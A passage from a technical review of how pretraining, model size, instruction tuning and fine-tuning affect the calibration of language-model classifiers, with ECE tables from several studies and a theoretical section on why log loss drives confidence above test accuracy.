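| Mini | 4 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 7.1 | 15.6 | 10.0 |
| Small | 4 | 3.6 | 3.9 | 7.6 | 14.6 | 9.0 |
| Medium | 8 | 4.5 | 3.1 | 7.8 | 15.4 | 8.8 |
| Base | 12 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 8.1 | 7.3 | 7.6 |

Dan and Roth conclude that smaller models are as well calibrated as BERT-base in-domain, and sometimes better. ECE did not change consistently with model size across tasks. It rose with size on SST-2, but the largest model did best on QQP, and the smallest and largest were about equal on SNLI. On CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical, Tiny had an ECE of 2.3 and Base 4.3, but the test set had only 532 sentences. A perfectly calibrated model that is right 75% of the time could easily have an ECE of about 3 on a set that small.

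Size had the clearest effect when models fine-tuned on SNLI were tested on MNLI. Base had less than half the ECE of any smaller BERT, and its accuracy was 70%, compared with 48% for Tiny. The sizes differed much less when models fine-tuned on Quora questions were tested on tweets, which matches Desai and Durrett's result that no model did well on TwitterPPDB.

Dan and Roth also tested ALBERT, which uses the same weights in all 12 layers and so has only 12 million parameters. After training on SNLI, its ECE on MNLI was 8.4, close to BERT-base's. The number and width of layers may therefore matter more for calibration than the number of separate weights.

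Their BERT-base results are reassuringly close to Desai and Durrett's on the same tasks, e.g. 2.7 and 2.5 on SNLI, and 7.3 and 7.0 on MNLI. This makes it reasonable to set Tiny, which is pretrained, beside ESIM, which is not. Each has about 4 million parameters:

| | SNLI | SNLI → MNLI | QQP | QQP → TwitterPPDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny BERT, pretrained | 2.6 (82%) | 19.6 (48%) | 3.1 (84%) | 8.9 (86%) |
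| ESIM, not pretrained | 1.3 (88%) | 12.8 (61%) | 3.7 (88%) | 8.4 (84%) |

Pretraining gave the tiny model no advantage out-of-domain, where the model was less accurate and worse calibrated than ESIM on MNLI. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the tiny model, because nearly all its parameters are in its table of word vectors (30,000 tokens with 128 numbers each), leaving few for the layers that combine those vectors. Even so, the result suggests that the benefit Desai and Durrett saw on MNLI requires both pretraining and a reasonably large model.

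### Different encoders

Xiao and colleagues compared five pretrained encoders, each in a base version with 109 to 140 million parameters and a large version with 335 to 350 million. Besides BERT and RoBERTa, they used:

- XLNet, which learns to predict words in a shuffled order;
- ELECTRA, which learns to spot words that another network has replaced;
- DeBERTa, a modification of RoBERTa.

The learning rate was chosen separately for each model and dataset. For sentiment, models were trained on film reviews and tested out of domain on restaurant reviews. For the other two tasks, models trained on MNLI were tested on SNLI, and models trained on SWAG were tested on HellaSWAG.

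All five encoders were worse calibrated out-of-domain than in-domain. BERT had the highest in-domain ECE on all three tasks, which agrees with Desai and Durrett's finding that RoBERTa was better calibrated than BERT in-domain. ELECTRA had the lowest ECE, or close to it, throughout. XLNet's ECE rose most when the domain changed.

Xiao and colleagues suggest that BERT did worse because of its smaller pretraining corpus, 16 GB compared with 85 to 161 GB for the others. This is plausible, but the encoders also differ in other ways, including the pretraining task and, for DeBERTa, the architecture. The researchers could not afford to pretrain their own models, so they could not vary the corpus alone. The image study that varied only the amount of pretraining data found little consistent effect in-domain.

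Xiao and colleagues confirm Dan and Roth's finding about model size with more models. The large versions usually had a slightly higher ECE in-domain and a lower one out-of-domain. On SWAG, however, the large versions were clearly better calibrated even in-domain. Xiao and colleagues interpret this as larger models being more aware of their uncertainty when reasoning. A simpler explanation may be that SWAG leaves more room for improvement, since Desai and Durrett's RoBERTa got only 82% right on it, compared with 91% on SNLI and QQP. Out-of-domain, the encoders with lower error rates also tended to have lower ECEs.

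### When the target texts are unlike the pretraining corpus

In all these experiments, "out-of-domain" means the test texts differ from the target dataset. The target dataset may also differ from the texts used for pretraining. For example, BERT was pretrained on Wikipedia and books but might be fine-tuned on hospital notes or short injury reports.

Mohta and Raffel (2021) qualified Hendrycks and colleagues' claim by examining this second kind of shift in *The Impact of Domain Shift on the Calibration of Fine-Tuned Models*. They found that pretraining improves calibration less as the pretraining and fine-tuning domains move further apart.

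Hendrycks and colleagues had seen little sign of this. Pretraining on Places365, a set of scene photographs, helped on CIFAR-10, which contains objects and animals, almost as much as pretraining on ImageNet did. The calibration error, in the version that squares the gaps, was 3.1 with Places365 pretraining, 2.9 with ImageNet pretraining and 6.4 when training from scratch. But photographs of scenes and objects are fairly similar, so this is a mild test.

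Dan and Roth's results include a case that might reflect the same problem in text. BERT-base had an ECE of 5.7 after fine-tuning on tweets and 1.5 after fine-tuning on Quora questions, with almost the same accuracy on both. Tweets are less like Wikipedia than Quora questions are. However, the training sets contained about 47,000 pairs of tweets and 364,000 pairs of questions, so dataset size could equally explain the difference in ECE.

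### Newer models

More recent work rarely includes a model without pretraining, but it can show whether the patterns in size and domain still hold. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) fine-tuned two sizes of Qwen3, a model that generates text, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. Under several kinds of shift, ECE after ordinary fine-tuning averaged 12.6 points for both, so the rule that larger models are better calibrated out-of-domain did not hold here. The larger model was still far more accurate on these texts, with about 80% right compared with 64% for the smaller one in the most elaborate version of the training. The gap between domains remained even with temperature scaling, with ECE at 2 to 4 points in-domain and 8 to 17 when the subject of the texts changed.

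In *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification*, Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two multilingual encoders to recognise four emotions in social-media posts. The three best systems with no training on the task scored on average about 1 F1 point below encoders fine-tuned on the same dataset as the test texts, but 8 to 15 points above encoders fine-tuned on a different one. F1 doesn't measure calibration, but these scores imply that the encoders' accuracy fell considerably when the dataset changed, so their confidence would have to fall by a similar amount for them to stay calibrated.

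There is very little evidence on ModernBERT, a 2024 successor to BERT. *Team DACTYL at PAN 2026* (2026) used the large version to detect AI-written text and had to divide the logits by 2.15 to get good probabilities, so the model's original confidence was much too high. But the team had trained it on a loss that rewards ranking AI texts above human ones, which does little to make the probabilities accurate. Ordinary fine-tuning on log loss might give a very different result.

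### Effects of accuracy and training

Pretraining usually raises accuracy, and this alone can lower the ECE. If a classifier always has a confidence of 0.95, its ECE is 35 points when it is right 60% of the time and 5 points when it is right 90% of the time. In both cases, its confidence is the same for easy and hard texts.

Desai and Durrett's figures allow a rough check on whether this happened, because a model's mean confidence can't differ from its accuracy by more than its ECE. On MNLI, RoBERTa was right on 78.8% of pairs with an ECE of 3.6, so its mean confidence was at least 75.2%. ESIM was right on 60.9% with an ECE of 12.8, so its mean confidence was at most 73.7%. RoBERTa was therefore more confident than ESIM on unfamiliar text, and its ECE was lower because its accuracy was higher by an even larger margin.

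The pattern is different on HellaSWAG, where DA was right on only 32% of the examples and had an ECE of 40 points. If it was overconfident throughout, its mean confidence was about 73%. RoBERTa was more accurate and less confident, with a mean confidence of at most 54%. That is closer to the hope that a pretrained model will be less confident when it is likely to be wrong. But the drop in confidence mostly disappears when RoBERTa is compared with ESIM, whose mean confidence was at most 52%.

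One could separate the two effects by fine-tuning the pretrained model on few enough labeled examples that its accuracy matched that of the model without pretraining. But the number of examples may itself affect calibration, so this would add another difference between the models.

DA and ESIM are also smaller than BERT and RoBERTa and differ in design. They are not entirely free of pretraining, because they start from GloVe word vectors, which are learned from a large unlabelled corpus. Desai and Durrett fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa for at most three epochs, with early stopping, and took the small networks from existing implementations. They did no wider search for good settings, and a different training schedule could plausibly change the ECE by as much as the 1-point differences on SNLI and QQP.

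A cleaner experiment would train BERT's architecture on the target dataset from random weights and compare it with the pretrained version. Desai and Durrett, Dan and Roth, and Xiao and colleagues did not run this comparison. It would still face the problem in Hendrycks and colleagues' experiment, since a randomly initialised network needs many more epochs to learn the task. Training both networks for the same number of epochs would either undertrain the randomly initialised one or train the pretrained one well past the point where it fits its training data. Measuring calibration repeatedly during both runs and comparing the networks at equal training loss, as well as at the end, would be more informative.

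## Measurements of the same model before and after fine-tuning

When researchers compare a pretrained model with a different network, a gap in calibration may come from pretraining or from other differences in design, size or training. Measuring one model before and after fine-tuning avoids this problem. The first measurement is difficult, though, because standard fine-tuning starts with a randomly initialized classification layer, so there is no useful classifier to score beforehand. Researchers have therefore either measured a different ability before fine-tuning or used models that generate text, which can give class probabilities both before and after.

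### Word probabilities before fine-tuning

He et al. measured RoBERTa's calibration on its pretraining task, predicting hidden words, in seven collections of text. They compared the model's confidence in its best guesses with how often those guesses were right. One collection, WikiText-103, comes from Wikipedia, which was part of the pretraining corpus. The other six are the datasets that Desai and Durrett used. He et al. hid 15% of the tokens, as in pretraining, and then 30% and 50%.

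The table gives the ECE in points. For comparison, the last column shows the ECE that Desai and Durrett measured for RoBERTa's class probabilities after fine-tuning.

| Texts | Words, 15% hidden | Words, 50% hidden | Classes, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103 | 3.9 | 4.3 | – |
| SNLI | 3.0 | 5.8 | 1.9 |
| QQP | 4.2 | 6.2 | 2.3 |
| SWAG | 5.7 | 6.9 | 1.8 |
| MNLI | 2.7 | 5.7 | 3.6 (fine-tuned on SNLI) |
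| TwitterPPDB | 7.5 | 10.1 | 9.6 (fine-tuned on QQP) |
| HellaSWAG | 3.2 | 4.8 | 11.9 (fine-tuned on SWAG) |

He et al. conclude that RoBERTa is relatively well calibrated at filling in words, even on text unlike its pretraining corpus. They also consider it robust because hiding half the words raised the ECE by at most 3 points. That rise is small in absolute terms, but it roughly doubled the ECE on SNLI and MNLI.

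The table only partly supports their claim that fine-tuning destroys this good calibration. On the three datasets used for fine-tuning, the class probabilities afterwards had a lower ECE than the word probabilities had before. The ECE was higher afterwards only on the three out-of-domain datasets, and the HellaSWAG figure is one of the unstable ones discussed in the previous section.

Neither comparison can show whether fine-tuning made calibration better or worse, because the two columns are for different tasks. Before fine-tuning, the model chooses among about 50,000 tokens to fill a gap, and afterwards it chooses among two to four answers. A model could be well calibrated on one task and badly calibrated on the other even if fine-tuning erased nothing it had learned.

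### Confidence during fine-tuning on QQP

For their other evidence, He and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on QQP, a dataset of Quora question pairs, with the default settings of a widely used software library. As training went on, they recorded the model's average confidence on other QQP pairs, pairs of tweets from TwitterPPDB, and text from WikiText-103, which is unrelated to the task.

Confidence rose on the tweets, the Quora questions and the Wikipedia text. It exceeded accuracy by more on the tweets than on the Quora questions, so the ECE was higher on the tweets. Confidence was highest on the Wikipedia text throughout, and reached nearly 100% there after three epochs. He et al. point out that neither temperature scaling nor early stopping would correct this ordering. With two classes, temperature scaling never changes which of two texts gets the higher confidence, and at every possible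 stopping point, confidence was already highest on the irrelevant Wikipedia text.

He and colleagues also plotted the encoder's vectors for texts from different sources. Before fine-tuning, the sources were fairly easy to tell apart. Afterwards, they overlapped much more, and texts from the same source were more spread out. They call this catastrophic forgetting, meaning that training on a new task overwrites what a network learned earlier. In their view, the pretrained features represent many kinds of text well enough to support sensible confidence, and fine-tuning on one task distorts those features.

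The plots are the stronger part of this argument because they don't depend on comparing words with classes. If the encoder gives a tweet nearly the same vector as a Quora question, the new layer can't assign the tweet much lower confidence. However, the plots reduce 768 dimensions to two, which can distort distances, so they are suggestive at best.

The rise in confidence is weaker evidence of forgetting. A new layer with small random weights gives both classes a probability of about 50%, so confidence has to rise for the model to learn anything. The near-certainty on Wikipedia text may also be reasonable. The classifier judges whether two questions mean the same thing, so it was right if it was almost certain that passages of Wikipedia are not a pair of matching questions. These texts have no labels for the task, so its confidence on them can't be compared with its accuracy.

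Scoring the model's word predictions again after fine-tuning would directly test whether it forgot what it learned in pretraining, but not whether forgetting caused the poor class probabilities. Trials by He et al. of methods that preserve the pretrained features come closer to testing that.

### Base and instruction-tuned models

Models that generate text allow a fairer comparison because, both before and after further training, they can assign a probability to each of the letters A to D as the next token after a multiple-choice question. Most studies that make this comparison look at instruction tuning, which trains a pretrained model (here called the base model) to follow requests and answer as an assistant. Instruction tuning usually combines fine-tuning on example answers with training on human preferences.

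*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six base models with their instruction-tuned versions on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions from 57 subjects. It tested the tuned versions with the same plain prompt as the base models and, separately, with the chat template, the formatting that marks the user's words and the assistant's. The table gives the ECE in points, with accuracy in brackets.

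| Model | Base | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 6.6 (63%) | 11.8 (69%) | 16.7 (69%) |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 5.7 (74%) | 8.0 (79%) | 10.9 (79%) |
| Qwen3, 4B | 4.3 (68%) | 24.0 (70%) | 24.2 (73%) |
| Qwen3, 30B | 4.0 (81%) | 11.3 (82%) | 13.7 (83%) |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 6.2 (49%) | 38.4 (57%) | 42.1 (58%) |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 10.3 (73%) | 22.3 (74%) | 24.5 (74%) |
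| Average | 6.2 (68%) | 19.3 (72%) | 22.0 (73%) |

With the plain prompt, instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on average and ECE by 13.1. The chat template raised ECE by another 2.7 points. Calibration worsened in every model, and in each family it worsened more in the smaller model.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues write that they scored the probabilities of all four options, not just the chosen one, but one of their reported scores is too high for that method. Under it, the Brier score is at most 0.5 for a question answered wrongly and 0.25 for one answered correctly. A model that is right 57% of the time therefore cannot average above 0.36, yet the tuned Gemma 4B has a reported score of 0.38. The figures probably cover only the chosen answer, which would make them comparable with the other ECEs in this report. In that case, assuming the tuned Gemma 4B was overconfident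 throughout, it was about 95% confident on average while getting 57% of its answers right.

Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, found the same pattern on MMLU in several families of open models. They also fine-tuned base models on a single dataset of instructions and example answers. Calibration got worse, which shows that this can happen even without training on human preferences. Label smoothing reduced the damage.

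Their explanation is that fine-tuning makes a model's features less diverse. They rely on a theorem in which the upper limit on calibration error for unfamiliar data rises as the features become more redundant. The explanation fits He and colleagues' plots, in which different kinds of text became harder to tell apart. But a higher limit does not mean a higher error, and the theorem assumes that every pair of features follows a two-dimensional normal distribution, which is unlikely in a language model.

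The harm is less consistent in text classification. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (Ganesh, Dozier and Seals, 2026) reports that instruction tuning had an inconsistent effect on calibration. The models sorted requests to a voice assistant into 60 intents, such as setting an alarm, with no examples to learn from. Their ECEs are rougher than those on MMLU because there were only 500 test requests and the models wrote out the intent as free text, so confidence was the probability of the exact words they produced.

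Instruction tuning is also very different from fine-tuning a classifier. Researchers train a model on many kinds of request and then test it on questions that the training did not target, whereas someone who fine-tunes RoBERTa to detect spam tests it on spam detection. The MMLU results are therefore closer to the out-of-domain tests in the previous section than to the in-domain ones, and they do not show that fine-tuning on a single task makes a model overconfident at that task.

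### Fine-tuning on one prediction task

Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations*, fine-tuned and tested models on the same task, predicting whether a user will like or dislike a reader comment on RTL.lu, a Luxembourgish news site. The model sees 3 to 71 comments that the user has already liked or disliked, then assigns probabilities to the tokens 1 (like) and 0 (dislike) for the next one. They trained two sizes of Ministral 3 for one epoch on 57,185 cases and tested them on 13,759 cases from other users.

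| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, before | 49.1% | 16.5 | 66.3% | 64.8% |
| 3B, after | 70.9% | 0.87 | 73.0% | 64.3% |
| 8B, before | 53.6% | 20.0 | 74.9% | 72.0% |
| 8B, after | 75.8% | 0.56 | 78.3% | 66.2% |

An ECE of 0.56 is about what a perfectly calibrated model would get by chance on a test set of this size. Before fine-tuning, both models did worse than a simple rule that predicts from the share of comments the user has liked so far. That rule had an accuracy of 59% and an ECE of 6.4.

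The larger model's ECE fell after fine-tuning because its accuracy rose by 22 points and caught up with its confidence. Its mean confidence, calculated by weighting the last two columns by accuracy, rose only from 73.6% to 75.3%. Its confidence scores also separated right answers from wrong ones better, with the gap between the two growing from 3 points to 12.

This is the clearest case of fine-tuning repairing calibration, but the conditions were favourable. There was plenty of data, and the models trained on each case only once, so they had little chance to memorise the answers. Likes are also hard to predict, so the models still made many errors on the training data, which kept their confidence down. The models were already instruction-tuned, so fine-tuning may have partly undone damage that instruction tuning had done to their calibration. The test cases came from the same website as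 the training data, so the result doesn't cover out-of-domain texts.

### The 216 comparisons

A larger study seems to show that fine-tuning on one task is about as likely to harm confidence scores as to improve them. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) covers six models and three tasks: translating English into Afrikaans, answering questions about a passage (SQuAD) and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). It tests 12 ways of calculating confidence, which gives 216 combinations. After fine-tuning, the scores got worse in 112 combinations and better in 104. The change was statistically significant in 43 of the declines and 47 of the improvements.

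The measure here is the prediction-rejection ratio rather than the ECE. To compute it, one discards the model's answers from least to most confident and tracks the average quality of those that remain. A ratio of 1 means this order is as good as discarding the worst answers first, and 0 means it is no better than chance. The ratio measures only ranking, so a model could become badly overconfident while its ratio stayed the same.

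The nearly even split is also partly an artefact. Some of the 12 scores, such as the average probability of the model's tokens, rise when the model is confident. Others rise when it is uncertain, such as average token entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible tokens. The analysis did not reverse the scores that rise with uncertainty. For BART, one of the smaller models, fine-tuning on SQuAD raised the ratio by 0.63 for token probability and lowered it by 0.64 for token entropy. Both changes reflect the same improvement, but the analysis counted one as an improvement and the other as a decline.

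Of the 12 scores, average token probability is the closest to a classifier's confidence, and it has the right direction. With that score alone, ranking improved in 13 of the 18 combinations of model and task, and four of the five declines were in mathematics. Even these results are hard to interpret, because before fine-tuning a model may continue the text instead of attempting the task, and its confidence in such an output means little.

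The study is more informative about individual answers. Their token probabilities tended to rise between the first epoch and the end of fine-tuning, whether or not the answers improved. For Llama 3.1 on SQuAD, 51% of answers gained confidence while losing quality, and 12% lost confidence while gaining quality. The reverse was common for Flan-T5, another of the smaller models, where 80% of translations lost confidence while improving. Still, a model's ranking can improve while it becomes more overconfident.

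### Confidence that a model states in words

Users of a chat model often can't see its token probabilities, but they can ask how sure it is. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked their models for a percentage on each of the four MMLU options in turn. The ECE averaged 39 points for the base models, 55 after instruction tuning and 61 with the chat template. Some of this depends on how the answer is presented, since the tuned models' stated confidence averaged 18 points higher when an answer appeared as their own than when the same answer appeared as the user's.

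In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined how narrower fine-tuning affects stated confidence. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on three kinds of material and tested it each time on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The model chose an answer and gave its confidence from 0 to 100. The table shows the changes caused by standard fine-tuning, with the Brier score multiplied by 100.

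| Fine-tuned on | TruthfulQA accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about 200 invented authors | −13.9 | +14.7 |
| Instructions in Galician | −7.8 | +6.2 |
| Chemistry questions | −5.9 | +1.4 |

Prashant and colleagues treat the increases in Brier score (higher is worse) as a loss of calibration, but the score also rises when accuracy falls. If a model always states 90% confidence, each percentage point of lost accuracy adds 0.8 points to the score. At that rate, the lost accuracy would add 11.1, 6.2 and 4.7 points in the three settings, which is most of the first increase, all of the second and more than all of the third.

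Another result from Prashant and colleagues is better evidence that stated confidence itself got worse. They fine-tuned the model on the invented authors with a method that lowers the learning rate when the training loss is high. TruthfulQA accuracy fell by only 2.6 points, but the Brier score still rose by 9.1. Such a small loss of accuracy can hardly explain that rise, so learning new facts did make the model's stated confidence less reliable on unrelated questions. They did not report whether it was reliable on questions about the invented authors, which is what matters to someone who fine-tunes a model for one task and uses it only for that.

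### Examples the model already knows

The effect of fine-tuning may also depend on how much of the training data is new to the model. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* with Llama 3 8B and OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Before fine-tuning, they asked the model each question several times and used its answers to sort the questions into known and unknown. They then built six training sets of equal size, ranging from all unknown to all known questions.

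The more known questions a training set contained, the worse the calibration was on OpenBookQA and two other question sets. Replacing a fifth of the unknown questions with known ones was enough to raise the ECE. Accuracy showed no such regular pattern.

Wang and colleagues also tracked accuracy and confidence during training. With known questions, accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps, but confidence kept rising until it averaged over 85% on both right and wrong answers. With unknown questions, accuracy and confidence rose together, and confidence separated right from wrong answers better. This fits Guo and colleagues' explanation of overconfidence, since only extra confidence can lower the loss on a question the model already answers correctly. To lower the loss on a question it gets wrong, the model has to change its answer, which can also raise its accuracy on similar questions.

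Deleting known examples did not reliably improve calibration. Removing a quarter of them improved it on ARC-Challenge, another set of science questions, but made it worse on OpenBookQA. Deleting examples also shrinks the training set, which may itself affect calibration. The experiment with only unknown questions is rather artificial too. It contains only questions that the model tended to get wrong, so training may lower the model's confidence in its first choice in general, for reasons that have little to do with new knowledge.

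Wang and colleagues tested instruction-tuned models on question answering, so it is uncertain how far their result applies to a classifier with a new layer. If it does apply, it matters a lot for ordinary text classification, because pretrained models can often do much of the task before fine-tuning. For example, most of the news articles that Schick and Schütze's RoBERTa sorted without any training on the task would count as known under a test like Wang and colleagues'.

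### When fine-tuning harms calibration and when it repairs it

Fine-tuning nearly always leaves a model confident, so its ECE depends on whether its accuracy matches that confidence. The studies therefore disagree less than their main results seem to. In predicting likes, the 8B model's accuracy rose by 22 points after fine-tuning and its mean confidence rose by 2. When Google instruction-tuned Gemma 3 4B, the model's accuracy on MMLU rose by 7 points, while its mean confidence rose from at most 56% to about 95%.

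Fine-tuning is most likely to improve calibration when the model starts out confident but poor at the task, is trained on many examples that are new to it, and is tested on texts from the same source. It is most likely to worsen calibration when the model is tested on something other than what it was trained on, as with instruction tuning and the invented authors, or when it already knows most of the training examples. Wang and colleagues' result suggests that training on examples the model already knows can harm calibration even in-domain.

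A small target dataset on a familiar subject, such as a few hundred film reviews, differs greatly from the case where fine-tuning worked best. Pretraining probably covered much of the material, and fine-tuning repeats each example several times. The low in-domain ECEs in Desai and Durrett's experiments came from datasets at least a hundred times larger, so they are weak evidence that a model fine-tuned on such a small dataset would be well calibrated.

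## Why confidence outruns accuracy during fine-tuning

Log loss on any set of texts is lowest when a classifier's confidence matches its accuracy on those texts. Fine-tuning therefore pushes a classifier towards calibration only on the fine-tuning dataset, where the classifier is usually far more accurate than it will be on new texts.

### Log loss and the scale of the logits

Take a two-class classifier that has the same confidence c in every answer and gets a share a of its answers right. Its confidence depends on the margin m, which is the logit of the predicted class minus the logit of the other class:

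c = 1 / (1 + exp(−m))

The average log loss is −a ln c − (1 − a) ln(1 − c). Differentiating it with respect to the margin gives

slope of the loss = c − a

A wider margin lowers the training loss when confidence is below training accuracy and raises it when confidence is above. A classifier that gets 80% of its training texts right therefore has its lowest training loss at a confidence of 0.8. If it gets all of them right, its accuracy is 1 and its confidence is always lower, so a wider margin always lowers the loss.

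This also holds with more classes and varying confidence. For a text whose true class is y, the log loss is

ln(1 + Σⱼ exp(−(z_y − zⱼ)))

where the sum runs over the other classes. If the model classifies the text correctly, every difference z_y − zⱼ is positive, and multiplying all the logits by a number above 1 shrinks every term in the sum. So once a model classifies every training text correctly, scaling up its logits always lowers the training loss, and no prediction changes.

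Suppose a classifier gets all its training texts right and 90% of the test texts, and has the same confidence in every answer. Scaling up its logits has these effects:

| Confidence | Margin | Training loss | Test loss | Test accuracy | Test ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 2.2 | 0.105 | 0.325 | 90% | 0 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 0.010 | 0.470 | 90% | 9 |
| 0.999 | 6.9 | 0.001 | 0.692 | 90% | 9.9 |

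Raising confidence from 0.90 to 0.99 cuts the loss by 0.095 on each text the classifier gets right and raises it by 2.3 on each one it gets wrong. The classifier gets every training text right, so higher confidence only lowers the training loss. On the test set, where it gets 10% of texts wrong, the ECE approaches 10 points as confidence approaches 1.

In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved their main result for a linear classifier trained indefinitely on data that a linear boundary can separate without errors. No finite weights minimise the log loss on such data. Under gradient descent, the weights keep growing in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, and the training loss falls in proportion to one over the number of steps. Moving from a confidence of 0.99 to 0.999 therefore takes about ten times as many steps.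 The boundary also turns slowly towards the one with the widest margin, so accuracy on new data can still improve while the validation loss rises. This is a good reason to keep training after the last training error has disappeared.

The theorem is relevant to small text datasets because the new layer in a standard classifier is linear. That layer takes a vector of 768 numbers for each text, and in 768 dimensions a linear boundary can almost always separate up to 769 texts into two classes, even if the labels are random. Full fine-tuning also changes the vectors, so it can fit much larger datasets.

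### When minimising the loss gives calibration

In *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) analysed the opposite case, in which training produces a well-calibrated model. Log loss and the Brier score are both proper losses, meaning that the true probabilities minimise their expected value. In theory, the best possible model is therefore calibrated. Many real models are also well calibrated, even though they are rarely close to the best possible.

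They explain this by considering simple adjustments to a classifier's output, such as turning every 0.99 into 0.90. Replacing each of a miscalibrated classifier's probabilities with the actual frequency of the outcomes given that probability lowers its expected loss, but no such adjustment can lower the loss of a perfectly calibrated classifier. A classifier can therefore be calibrated despite a high loss, as long as no adjustment of this kind would reduce that loss. In the example above, turning 0.99 back into 0.90 would cut the test loss from 0.470 to 0.325, so the overconfident classifier is far from meeting this condition.

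Błasiok and colleagues also proved a version for classifiers that are only roughly calibrated. For two classes and the squared loss,

(calibration error)² ≤ largest possible gain ≤ 2 × calibration error

The gain is how much the best adjustment reduces the loss, counting only adjustments that change gradually with the probability. The calibration error is a smoothed, bin-free measure related to the ECE. A similar result has been proved for log loss.

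A model satisfies this condition only if it is flexible enough to make the adjustments itself. Training only the new layer of a two-class classifier amounts to logistic regression, which may not be flexible enough. In one of their examples, inputs of the first class are spread evenly between −3 and 1, and those of the second between −1 and 3. The classes are equally common in the overlap, so no classifier can be right more than half the time there. The best logistic curve has a slope of about 1.45, so its confidence rises to 0.81 at the edge of the overlap, where accuracy is still 50%. Just outside the overlap, confidence is hardly any higher, but accuracy is 100%.

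Deep networks can represent many more adjustments, since a few extra layers can compute one. Błasiok and colleagues think that ordinary training usually finds these adjustments, but they argue this only informally. They prove that training produces a calibrated model if it minimises the loss plus a penalty on the model's complexity, as long as an adjustment adds little to that complexity. It is an open question whether the usual training methods behave like this.

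The results also concern the loss over all the data the model might be given, not the loss on a training set. Błasiok and colleagues consider this a reasonable simplification for language models trained on each example once, but it is a poor one for a classifier trained on a small dataset several times over.

### Why pretraining and fine-tuning differ

In a single pass over a corpus, every batch is new to the model. If its word probabilities become too confident, it gives very low probabilities to some words in the next batch. This raises the loss, and training lowers the confidence again. In repeated passes over 500 labelled reviews, the model soon classifies all 500 correctly. Its mistakes on other reviews never enter the loss, so nothing counteracts the rise in confidence.

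Words are also much harder to predict than most class labels. Several words can fit the same gap, so even an ideal model would often be wrong and could not lower its loss by putting nearly all its probability on one word. The label of a film review usually follows from its text, and a model can reach nearly 100% accuracy on the training reviews.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* applies the same theory to base language models. It shows that a model is calibrated under a given rule for sorting outputs exactly when none of a matching set of small changes to its probabilities would lower its loss. It then assumes that base models are nearly optimal in this sense on their pretraining distribution. This is plausible for a well-trained model, but fine-tuning on a small dataset gives no reason to expect it to hold afterwards.

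The number of passes over the training data matters less than how much better a model does on that data than on new data. Devlin and colleagues went over BERT's corpus about 40 times, but the corpus had 3.3 billion words and the smaller BERT has 110 million weights, so it could memorise only a small part of the text.

### The gap between training and test error

Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, made this idea measurable. They split a network's test ECE into its ECE on the training set and the difference between the two. From experiments with networks trained on log loss, they concluded that the training ECE is close to zero throughout training, even while the network still makes many training errors. They also found that test and training ECE differ by no more than the test and training error rates do. Together, these findings imply that, approximately,

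test ECE ≤ test error − training error

A classifier that misclassifies 12% of test examples and 9% of training examples should then have an ECE of at most about 3 points. If training continues until the classifier makes no training errors and the test error stays at 12%, the ECE can rise to 12 points.

In their main experiment, a network learned to tell cars from trucks by training on 10,000 small synthetic images for 100 passes. Early on, training and test ECE were both below 5 points, although test error was over 20%. The network then began to make most of its predictions with confidence above 0.9. From that point, test ECE rose while test error kept falling, and the two ended close together. When the same kind of network trained on new images in every pass, its test ECE stayed low.

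The limit held for several network designs and in a ten-class version of the task. But it is an observation, not a theorem, and Carrell and colleagues say that neither of their claims is always true. They used only images and networks without pretraining, and their test images came from the same source as the training images.

*Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (Tomihari and Sato, 2024) provides a partial check on pretrained text classifiers. Tomihari and Sato fine-tuned the smaller RoBERTa for ten epochs, kept the version that did best on a validation set, and averaged the results over five seeds. The table covers the seven datasets for which they report both accuracy and ECE.

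| Dataset | Task | Training texts | Test error (%) | Test ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB | Does the text imply a statement? | 225 | 18.6 | 15.6 |
| WSC | What does a pronoun refer to? | 498 | 36.5 | 6.3 |
| RTE | Does one text imply another? | 2,241 | 25.3 | 21.2 |
| MRPC | Do two sentences mean the same? | 3,301 | 11.9 | 10.7 |
| WiC | Does a word have the same meaning twice? | 5,400 | 34.1 | 25.9 |
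| BoolQ | Is the answer yes or no? | 8,484 | 21.3 | 13.6 |
| SST-2 | Is a film review positive? | 60,614 | 7.6 | 4.6 |

Tomihari and Sato don't report training errors, so we know only that the limit on ECE is at most the test error. All seven ECEs are below the corresponding test error. On CB, RTE and MRPC, the ECE is more than 80% of the test error, as one would expect if the models had learned to classify nearly all their training texts correctly.

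WSC is only an apparent exception, because the model learned nothing useful there. All five runs had the same accuracy, 63.46%, which almost certainly means the model always gave the more common answer. Its confidence stayed near that answer's frequency, so its ECE was fairly low.

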